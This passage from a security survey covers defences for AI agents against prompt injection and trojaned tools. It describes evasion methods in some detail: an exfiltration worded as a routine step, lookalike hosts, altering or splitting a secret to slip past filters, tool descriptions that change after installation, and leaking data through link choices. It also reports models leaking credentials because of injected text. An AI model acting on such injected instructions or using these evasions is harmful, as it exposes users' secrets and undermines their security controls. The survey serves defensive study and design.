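Models are less consistent than network filters. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) tested how much a model's resistance depends on the wording of an attack. They gave an agent a fake secret token, told it to send the token only to one trusted host, and asked it to summarise an attacker-controlled web page. The agent made a single decision, and its tool for sending data was a mock that only recorded the request.

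GPT-4o never leaked the token in 200 trials of ten openly worded types of attack. The researchers then rewrote one type so that sending the token looked like a routine technical step. GPT-4o leaked it in 40% of these trials overall and in 100% of trials with the two strongest wordings. Success rates for five paraphrases of one of those wordings ranged from 0% to 100%. The researchers estimated that an attacker who tried three of the paraphrases would have about a 96% chance of finding one that worked.

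In one version, the attacker's host had a name resembling the trusted one, and GPT-4o sent the token there in 70% of trials. A program that compares exact hostnames doesn't make this mistake. A closed list containing only the trusted host would have stopped every transfer in the study. Rahman and Kim count a transfer as a leak only if it goes to a different host, so the 0% leak rate they report for such a list is true "by construction" and was not measured.

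*Silent Egress* did run an allowlist. Its agent used Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model, and read web pages containing injected instructions. It sent private data to the attacker's server in 423 of 480 runs, or 88% (the study's abstract rounds this to 89%). In 95% of the successful attacks the agent's final answer looked harmless, so a check on the answer would have missed them. The researchers then tried several defences against one form of the attack, with 30 runs each:

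| Defence | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Labels marking web content as untrusted | 100% |
| An instruction to ignore commands in web content | 67% |
| Labels and instruction together | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 0% |

With the allowlist on, the model still tried to send the data in all 30 runs, and the filter blocked every attempt.

The leak rates are weak evidence of how current products behave. Both studies used old or small models with mock or local services, and the newest models in Shaikh and Montaruli's test followed injected instructions far less often. Rahman and Kim also tried some of their pages on the ChatGPT product, which didn't leak the secret in any of the 48 trials. The allowlist result should apply better to current products, since the filter doesn't depend on the model.

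Neither study tested an attacker with an account on an approved service. Rahman and Kim had one trusted host, and the list in *Silent Egress* contained a placeholder domain and three hosts belonging to the user's company. In the earlier notation, W(d) contained only trusted people for every host that mattered. The studies support closed lists of that kind, but they don't cover the developer's list, which includes a public registry and code host.

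### Searching outgoing data for secrets

A company that has to approve such hosts may also search outgoing traffic for secrets. The proxy decrypts each request and looks for known keys, or for text that resembles a key. This can catch accidental leaks and careless attackers, but it misses data in any form the filter doesn't recognise.

Rahman and Kim tested filters against pages that asked GPT-4o to alter the token before sending it. Without a filter, the model leaked the token in 56.7% of trials. A filter that searched for the exact token only reduced this to 50.0%. A better filter, which reversed the alterations it was designed to handle, cut those leaks to 0%, but one simple alteration it did not cover got through in every trial. Trojaned code is even harder to stop, because a program can transform data more reliably than a model can.

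An attacker can also split the data across several requests, so that no single request contains a recognisable secret. In *Silent Egress*, splitting cut the share of runs with a detectable leak in the first request from 97% to 26%, but it also made the attack fail more often. The exact size of this effect is doubtful, because the study reports a lower figure, 16%, for the first three requests, which must contain at least as many leaks as the first alone.

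The study also tested two content filters. No data got out with either, but the results are hard to interpret. With the filter for random-looking text, the model never tried to send the key, although it had tried in every run without defences and had no apparent way of knowing the filter was there.

It is easy to write a filter rule that recognizes access keys. Rules for customer complaints or source code are harder to write, because neither has a fixed format and an email tool may have good reason to send either.

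### Limits on methods, paths and accounts

Once a proxy decrypts traffic, it can also apply narrower rules than a list of hosts. *Avalon-M1* (2026), a report on training an AI model, describes a proxy that checks each request's host, HTTP method and path (the part of a web address after the hostname). The proxy applies an ordered list of rules, then ready-made rules for common package registries, and denies everything else. With rules like these, the developer could let the build download packages but not publish them, and let it push code only to the team's own repository.

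Path rules matter most on hosts that many customers share. *Caging the Agents* (2026), a security design for AI agents in healthcare, lets its operations agents reach hooks.slack.com, which hosts webhooks (addresses that accept messages from programs) for the chat service Slack. It states that the agents then cannot reach arbitrary webhooks, but they can still reach those of other Slack customers, which use the same host and differ only in path. A rule allowing only the company's own path would block those webhooks.

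A relay between an agent and a model provider can forward requests for some of the provider's functions and refuse the rest. *Who Grades the Agent?* (2026) describes such a relay in a system for testing coding agents. By default, it forwards only requests for the model to generate text, and it adds the provider's key itself. The restriction blocks file storage, which the Cowork attack used, as well as web search and code execution on the provider's machines, whose traffic would never reach the proxy.

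Account limits, such as the session-token proxy in Cowork, guard against an attacker who brings their own key. Google sells a broader version for its cloud. It limits where data can flow between Google services, even when a request carries valid credentials (Podala Narasimha, 2026, *Containing the Autonomous Operator*).

Network filters also need a rule for open redirects. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a design in which a single program opens all connections and checks every redirect against the allowlist. Each entry also specifies a port, so approving one service on a host does not approve the others.

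Network filters take upkeep. Because many programs keep their own list of trusted certificates, the setup described in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) required installing the proxy's certificate in the operating system and again for individual programming languages, then configuring the common package managers. Rules also need exceptions that are hard to predict. The *Avalon-M1* team found that the public registry for the Go language would serve later versions of the projects its agents were supposed to repair, presumably with the solutions included. It had to block those projects by name, along with copies under other owners. The team's proxy has a mode that logs what a rule would block without blocking it, which helps find some of these problems before they break anything.

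### Keys that stay outside the sandbox

Another approach is to keep valuable data, such as credentials, out of the agent's reach. *Tracekit Box* (2026) explains that an agent that can read a credential can send it anywhere. The web version of Claude Code already takes this approach with GitHub, using a proxy outside the sandbox to add the real access token.

Nous Research's *Egress credential-injection proxy (iron-proxy)*, part of the documentation for its Hermes agent, describes a proxy that keeps other services' keys out of the agent's sandbox, which holds a meaningless token in place of each one. When a program sends a request, the proxy decrypts it, replaces the token with the real key and forwards it. Someone who steals the token can't use it from another machine. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a similar feature for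 companies that run agents on its network.

If the developer's configuration file contained a substitute token, the text-cleaning tool could steal only that token. The real key would be safe even if the tool got past the allowlist, which is an advantage over filtering. But the proxy doesn't protect other data, and it adds keys to harmful requests as well as legitimate ones. With postmark-mcp, it would have attached the user's real Postmark token to the request to send the email with the hidden recipient.

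*aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a stricter gateway that supplies a key for a tool call only after authorising that call. The gateway can check only the calls that go through it.

The difficulty of setting this up depends on the service. A proxy can easily replace a key that programs send with each request. Some cloud services instead require programs to sign requests with the key, so the proxy has to do the signing. Tools that check a key's format when they start may also reject the substitute key they are given.

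### Private package mirrors

A build can get its packages without connecting directly to a public registry. A company can copy approved packages to an internal server, called a mirror, and remove the public registry from its allowlist. Programs can then download packages but cannot publish data to the registry, where strangers could read it. The system in the *Beam Model Technical Report* can redirect registry requests to a mirror or to a snapshot, which is a copy of the registry from a chosen date. A snapshot from before an attack also keeps the malicious release out of the build.

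Someone has to keep the mirror up to date, and a snapshot delays security fixes just as a pin does. Many mirrors reduce this work by fetching missing packages from the public registry on request. Some requests from the sandbox therefore still cause traffic outside it, as the *Beam* report acknowledges of its own system.

With these controls, the developer's three hosts would look like this:

| Approved host | Narrower rule | Who can still receive data |
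|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Text generation only, with the developer's own key | The provider |
| Package registry | Downloads only, from a private mirror | The company, plus the public registry if the mirror fetches packages on request |
| Code host | Pushes only to the team's private repository | The team and the code host |

### Separate rules for each tool

A single allowlist for the whole agent gives every tool the access that any one of them needs. If the developer runs the agent and its tools in one container and allows the mail provider, the text-cleaning tool can reach the mail provider too. With separate rules, only the agent's connection to the email tool could reach it.

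*Caging the Agents* divides access by job, so its research agents can reach GitHub but not Slack. Podala Narasimha goes further with a design for Kubernetes, a system for running containers across many machines. The design runs each tool server separately, with its own identity and minimal permissions, and blocks outgoing connections by default. The paper reports no measurements of how well this works.

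Network filtering for agents' tools is still uncommon. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a review of agents' defences, found that only some agents had even basic filtering.

Cloud platforms also make separate rules awkward. Podala Narasimha notes that the standard network rules on Amazon's managed Kubernetes service cannot use hostnames. Microsoft charges extra for hostname rules and warns that traffic may slow down above about 1,000 requests per second per pod, the unit in which Kubernetes runs containers. Google supports hostname rules but allows at most 50 IP addresses for each hostname. *Caging the Agents* found that teams that use IP addresses instead have to update their rules whenever a service's address changes. Someone also has to work out which hosts each new tool legitimately contacts.

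### Tasks that strict rules break

The best evidence on tasks that restrictions break comes from *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 coding agents on 89 programming tasks, first without restrictions and then under a strict policy. The policy allowed access to 205 domains, adapted from the default list for the web version of Claude Code. It also made most of the file system read-only and removed administrator rights.

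Success rates fell by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, depending on the agent, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. These changes reflect the whole policy, and the study does not isolate the effect of the network restrictions. Official solutions to 36 of the tasks needed outside hosts, and 21 of the 30 hosts involved were missing from the network list. Approved hosts offered equivalent files or packages for all but one task, which was the only one the network list alone made impossible.

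Agents put a lot of effort into finding those equivalents. The network filter blocked something in 500 of 2,051 trials, about ten times on average in each of those 500. The researchers read 200 restricted runs of two tasks and found that nearly all the extra effort went into workarounds, such as building a tool from source code. The proxy gave no reason when it refused a request. The proxy in *Avalon-M1* does give one, which might save some of this effort, but neither study tested that.

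The figure of one impossible task is low because the list of 205 domains includes so many places to get software, and some of those also let strangers publish. Davidovich and colleagues measured how much the policy disrupted tasks, but not how much theft it would prevent. The narrower rules above would probably break more tasks, but nobody has measured how many.

A language model can also judge each request, which saves writing detailed rules. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a system that intercepts a tool's file operations, program launches and network requests before they take effect. Fixed rules approve routine operations. For the rest, a language model reads the user's task and the operation, including the full content of any web request, and judges whether the operation is safe and necessary. In tests on 340 attacks, including trojaned tools, the attack success rate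 fell from 99% to 11%. The agent completed about as many ordinary tasks as before, but each task took 47 seconds longer and cost $0.0036 more. Many of the attacks damaged files or took control of the machine, so the 11% does not measure data theft alone.

### Detecting unusual traffic

Yuan and colleagues try to recognise a trojaned tool by its traffic, without using access rules. Their benchmark, MCPTrojanBench, covers 1,226 tools from 139 real MCP servers. The researchers modified the tools to carry out 29 attacks, including several forms of data theft and scans of the local network. They kept a trojaned tool only if an agent could call it and the attack ran, which left 24,756 combinations of tool and attack.

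Their detector, ShieldNet, works in three steps:

1. It records all network traffic during a tool call and decrypts web requests.
2. It turns the recording into a list of events in time order, such as a name lookup, a connection or a web request.
3. A small language model with 0.6 billion parameters reads the list and labels the call as harmless or as one of the known attacks.

The researchers trained the small model on examples from 30 servers, both harmless and trojaned. It learned which connections normally accompany a tool call, including the agent's own requests to its model provider. In one example, a tool that reports the time also copied a network device's settings. The tool returned the correct time, but the traffic contained dozens of requests unrelated to that task.

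On 109 servers that were not in its training data, the detector caught about 99.6% of trojaned tools, a figure calculated from the study's published scores. It wrongly flagged 2.2% of harmless tools, or 2.6% on kinds of server missing from its training. It did almost as well at detecting three types of attack that the researchers had left out of its training.

General-purpose models did much worse with the same traffic. GPT-6 Astra flagged 28% of harmless tools and Claude Opus 5 flagged 27%, mostly because they mistook routine messages between the test containers for a network scan. ShieldNet had seen those messages in training, so part of its advantage may be familiarity with the test network, and its false-alarm rate could be higher on a company's network.

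Because the detector checks every call, even a low false-alarm rate adds up. It wrongly flagged 0.8% of individual harmless recordings, which would mean about four false alarms a day for a team whose agents make 500 tool calls daily. The mistakes were concentrated among tools that legitimately exchange data with outside services, such as those that post to social media. Yuan and colleagues suggest adding a list of expected hosts for each server, which brings back some of the upkeep the detector was supposed to avoid. The detector also depends on decryption, without which it flagged 90% of harmless tools.

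The detector does not cover remote servers or harm that stays on the machine, such as deleting files. Every attack in the benchmark ran on every call. The researchers did not test tools that wait for a certain condition or send data out slowly, though a real attacker has good reason to build one. As with MalTool, the results may not carry over to postmark-mcp, which made no extra connections.

ShieldNet also raises an alarm without blocking anything. In live use with its default settings, the alert came an average of 5.8 seconds after the attack finished. Having the detector judge shorter stretches of traffic cut the delay to 0.4 seconds but raised false alarms from 2.9% to 16.5%. With either setting, the attacker would already have the developer's cloud key, and the developer would have to replace it.

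## Limiting what data and authority tools get

An operator who can't tell whether a tool is malicious can still limit what it can steal. The usual rule, least privilege, is to give each program only the access its job requires. Podala Narasimha takes this idea furthest, designing controls on the assumption that an attacker already chooses every call the agent makes.

### What the text-cleaning tool loses

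The text-cleaning tool needs to receive a paragraph and return one. The developer can therefore run it as a separate process in its own sandbox, with no shared folders, credentials or network access. This is how its reach would change:

| Resource | Ordinary installation | Least privilege |
|---|---|---|
| The paragraph to clean | Yes | Yes |
| The project folder, including the cloud key | Yes | No |
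| SSH keys, browser passwords and other personal files | Yes | No |
| Secrets in environment variables | Any that its process receives | None |
| The internet | Any host the laptop can reach | None |
| The model's context | Through its description and results | Through its description and results |

A hostile version could still save paragraphs until it was able to send them. Podala Narasimha recommends a new sandbox for each session, which would also remove anything the tool had saved.

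Some tools cannot work without a credential, so the operator has to limit what the credential allows. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), guidance from the US National Security Agency, describes how users gave GitHub's MCP server blanket access to their repositories, which let malicious or compromised tools read private code and publish it in public repositories. A credential limited to one repository would have prevented most of that.

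In Podala Narasimha's design, each token expires quickly and works with only one service. When an agent acts for a user, the token identifies both of them, and the server allows only what both may do. The short expiry stops a thief from using a stolen token the next day, but a malicious tool can misuse it immediately. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential does not show which actions the agent has permission to take.

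When a coding agent has to see cloud keys, Willison recommends using keys for accounts with strict spending limits and no access to live systems.

Least privilege does little against postmark-mcp, because any email tool needs access to the email and permission to send it. It also doesn't prevent the case in the last row of the table, where text from the sandboxed text-cleaner could lead the model to email the cloud key.

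### How CaMeL checks a call

Whether an email is a theft depends partly on where its contents and its recipient came from. Google DeepMind's CaMeL, published in 2025, keeps track of this. Simon Willison, who coined the term prompt injection, explains the design in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

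1. A "privileged" model reads the request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder.
2. CaMeL's interpreter, which runs the program, fetches the email and records that its contents are untrusted.
3. A "quarantined" model, which cannot call tools, reads the email and returns an address. The interpreter records that the address came from the email.
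4. Before sending the reminder, the interpreter checks the policy for the email tool, which accepts only trusted recipients. If the user's policies already list the address, the reminder goes out. Otherwise, CaMeL can ask the user.

Instructions hidden in the email cannot add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads them. They could still make the quarantined model return an attacker's address. Willison's two-model design from 2023 had this weakness, which CaMeL addresses by checking the recipient.

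### How FIDES labels data

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, which attaches two labels to each piece of data. The integrity label shows whether the data is trusted. The confidentiality label lists who may read it. If Ann, Bill and Cara may read one document, and Bill, Cara and Dev may read another, only Bill and Cara may read a summary of both.

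FIDES can check two rules before a tool call:

- **Integrity:** untrusted data must not have influenced the decision to make a consequential call, such as a bank transfer. A stricter version also requires the call's inputs to be trusted.
- **Confidentiality:** if S is the set of people who may read the data and R is the set of people who would receive it, the call may go ahead only if R ⊆ S.

R resembles W(d) from the discussion of allowlists, except that FIDES compares R with the permitted readers of each piece of data. If only the developer may read the cloud key, FIDES would block an email sending the key to a stranger, even if injected text completely controlled the model.

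An ordinary agent soon gets stuck under these rules, because everything it does after reading an untrusted email counts as untrusted. FIDES therefore stores the email in a variable and shows the planning model only the variable's name. The planning model can pass the variable to another tool, or have an isolated second model summarise the email, without reading the text.

Sometimes the planning model needs information about the contents, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, so an attacker can influence only one bit and can't pass instructions to the planning model.

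The design doesn't stop every leak. Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see the sequence of tools the agent calls may infer some private information. Their model also leaves out timing leaks, which are much like Lampson's covert channels.

### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. Attackers hide instructions in the data that tools return. With GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES with its policy checks turned off. With the checks on, AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three successful attacks, but the researchers examined them and judged that none was a real violation.

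The checks also stopped a lot of legitimate work:

| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent with checks | FIDES with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75% | 37% | 59% |
| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack | 93% | 20% | 48% |

The simple average falls from 84% of tasks for the unprotected agent to 50% for FIDES. Costa and colleagues call the loss "modest", but their smallest figure, 6.3%, comes from a stronger model, o1, with the policy checks off. With the checks on, o1 also raised FIDES from 41% to 68% in the travel environment.

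The designers intended some of these failures. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which is also how a prompt injection works. FIDES blocks the payment because it can't determine whether the user would have approved the file's instructions.

CaMeL's results on the same benchmark vary more. Three 2026 papers compare CaMeL with their own systems. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* takes its CaMeL figures from earlier work, *Kairos* ran CaMeL with its security policies on, and *SecureClaw* adapted the released code.

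| Source of the CaMeL result | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, o4-mini | 1 of 963 | 63–81%, depending on the environment |
| *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents*, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 963 | 1–54%, depending on the environment |
| *Kairos* | 0.4% | 40% |
| *SecureClaw* | 0 of 629 | 30% |

The security results agree closely, but the share of tasks completed seems to depend on the model, the policies and the adaptation. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that more capable models generally cope better with CaMeL's restrictions, so the strongest models of late 2026 may complete more tasks than these figures show.

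A better model won't recover every task, though. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), CaMeL completed 18 of 48 tasks with each of the two models tested when its policies were on. The paper cites the developers of a similar system, who observed that many tasks need data flows "that no secure policy would admit".

The extra model calls cost money too. For agents that operate a computer through its screen, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) reports that a CaMeL-style design uses 1.88 times as many tokens as an unprotected agent, and a FIDES-style design uses 29.6 times as many. The FIDES-style agent sends the planning model the full history at every step.

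### Hostile text and hostile code

Both systems do well when a trustworthy tool returns someone else's malicious text, which is the case AgentDojo tests. Attacks in a malicious tool's own description are harder to defend against. Costa and colleagues assume that tool descriptions are trusted, so their results don't cover tool poisoning.

The NSA describes a demonstration of this problem in which researchers connected an agent to a trusted WhatsApp server and a malicious server. The malicious server's tool description led the agent to expose the user's messages. The server had shown a harmless description at installation and switched to the malicious one after its second use.

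FIDES could still block the leak with its confidentiality rule if the messages had correct labels. An operator could also label the malicious server's description as untrusted, but then every call the model wrote after reading it would be untrusted, and FIDES would refuse all the consequential ones. A more practical defense would be to keep an unreviewed tool's description away from the planning model, perhaps by having the operator write a replacement.

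Neither system can detect what a tool does with data it properly received. Suppose a user of postmark-mcp asks the agent to email an invoice to a customer. The call passes every check because the user named the customer and the customer is allowed to read the invoice. After the checks finish, the server's own code adds the hidden recipient.

The text-cleaning tool raises a similar problem. To apply the confidentiality rule, the operator has to state who can read whatever the tool receives. If the tool works only locally, nobody outside the laptop can. But if the operator states this and the tool secretly sends its inputs to its author, FIDES allows the call based on a false statement. The sandbox with no network access makes the statement true, so data tracking works much better when added to least privilege than when used as a replacement for it.

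The policies may also contain mistakes. *SPA* (2026) notes that CaMeL's guarantees depend on someone writing correct and complete policies for each tool. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, says he has trouble thinking through such policies.

Newer designs extend the tracking. *ChainCaps* (2026) records where each value may still go, such as one folder or addresses with a certain prefix. *Flowsh* (2026) follows data through the agent's shell commands, which earlier systems treat as a single tool. Both could restrict a stolen key more precisely, but a trojaned remote server could still misuse any data it was supposed to receive.

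### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

People who assemble their own tools rarely write policies for them. Willison offers a simpler rule in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), which is that no agent should combine access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An attacker needs all three to steal data through prompt injection. The Model Context Protocol makes it easy to create this combination by accident because it encourages users to mix tools from different sources, though GitHub's MCP server had all three by itself.

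Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a design rule. Until someone can reliably detect prompt injection, an agent should have at most two of the three properties in a session. Meta's third property also includes changing anything, such as deleting a file, so the rule covers damage as well as theft. A person or another reliable check should supervise any agent that needs all three.

Meta uses an email assistant to show what each choice costs:

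| Property to remove | What the user gives up |
|---|---|
| Untrusted input | The assistant reads mail only from trusted senders |
| Private data | The assistant works in a test environment, without the real inbox |
| External communication | The assistant writes only to trusted recipients, or a person checks each draft |

The developer's agent has all three properties. It reads package documentation and a stranger's tool description, it can open the file that contains the cloud key, and it has an email tool. Removing the email tool wouldn't be enough, because the approved hosts also accept data. Moving the key out of the agent's reach is probably the least disruptive change, though source code and customer complaints would remain exposed.

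Meta also allows an agent to change configuration partway through a session. For example, the agent could research a problem on the internet, then permanently lose its connection before it opens internal files. Injected text may still be in its context, but the agent can no longer send the files out.

Supply-chain attacks weaken the option of accepting only trusted input, because an update can make a trusted author's tool malicious. The rule also covers only what the agent can do, so it doesn't restrict the code in a trojaned text-cleaning tool that runs outside a sandbox.

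Willison considers outside communication the easiest property to restrict without making an agent much less useful. OpenAI restricted it in 2026 with Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting that limits outgoing requests. Injected text can still make an answer wrong, and the setting removes some features. OpenAI's security chief said the setting was "not meant for everyone".

Restricting communication completely is hard. Claude's web-fetching tool, which should have opened only addresses from the user or a search, could also follow links on pages it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site with a separate link for each letter and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by choosing links. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following such links.

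### How well people review requests

CaMeL, Meta's rule and many products rely on a person to decide cases they cannot settle automatically. The evidence on how well people make these decisions is discouraging, although some of the best-known figures measure something else.

Claude Code users approve about 93% of permission requests, but that rate doesn't show how many dangerous requests they would approve. Anthropic later tested this with 1,053 paid developers, in a study that Willison describes, by replacing one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the developers refused it. They may have been less careful than they would be with their own employer's data, but that refusal rate is far too low for a last line of defence.

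Sandboxing reduces the number of permission requests developers have to judge. Anthropic reports 84% fewer permission prompts after it introduced Claude Code's sandbox. That should leave developers more attention for each request, but the figure doesn't show that they judged the remaining ones any better.

Anthropic tricked one employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude to steal credentials, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The result shows how reliably Claude followed the prompt, but one employee is too few to show how many would have pasted it. Anthropic concludes that only blocking the upload or keeping the credentials folder out of Claude's reach could have stopped the theft.

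An approval prompt also can't stop code that runs before the prompt appears. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of this problem in Claude Code. In the simplest case, a hook in a downloaded project ran during startup, before Claude Code had asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic fixed all three by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before reading the project's settings.

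A model can take over many of the decisions. Claude Code's auto mode, which became the default on most plans in August 2026, would have blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study of paid developers. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, none of 720 prompt injection attempts succeeded against three recent Claude models running in auto mode. Those attempts covered 72 scenarios, so they are weaker evidence than 720 different attacks.

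Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals but doubts that it would catch a supply-chain attack. He imagines a package whose documentation says to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests. Even if the helper is malicious, the command looks like normal setup, so neither a person nor a model can detect the theft by reading it.

### What OWASP and the NSA recommend

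*OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) introduces a list of ten risks for AI agents, released in December 2025 by OWASP, a community organisation that publishes software security guidance. The list has separate entries for tool misuse, abuse of identity and privilege, and supply-chain vulnerabilities. This separation helps describe an attack like postmark-mcp, in which a supply-chain compromise leads to the misuse of a legitimate permission. Aikido, a security company, highlights the list's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only as much autonomy as its task needs.

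The NSA's guidance, from May 2026, is more specific to MCP. It recommends that organisations:

- run each tool in isolation and deny it any files, data and internal networks it doesn't need
- keep tools that handle sensitive data apart from tools for public data
- send outgoing connections through a proxy that allows only specific addresses and methods
- treat every tool's output as untrusted, even if someone has vetted the tool
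- log each call with its exact inputs and the identities involved

The NSA also warns that approved servers can change without a new approval. It prefers local servers for private data, which is sensible only if its advice on isolation is followed too.

Both documents are advisory. OWASP has no power to impose rules. The NSA has formal responsibilities for protecting US national security systems, but it words these points as recommendations and attaches no penalties. A customer's contract or a regulator could still make some of them compulsory for a particular company.

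The NSA advises organisations to put MCP servers through their strictest code review. This is the most relevant recommendation for a tool that misuses access it needs, but few individual users have such a process, and reviewers would have to notice one extra recipient in the code.
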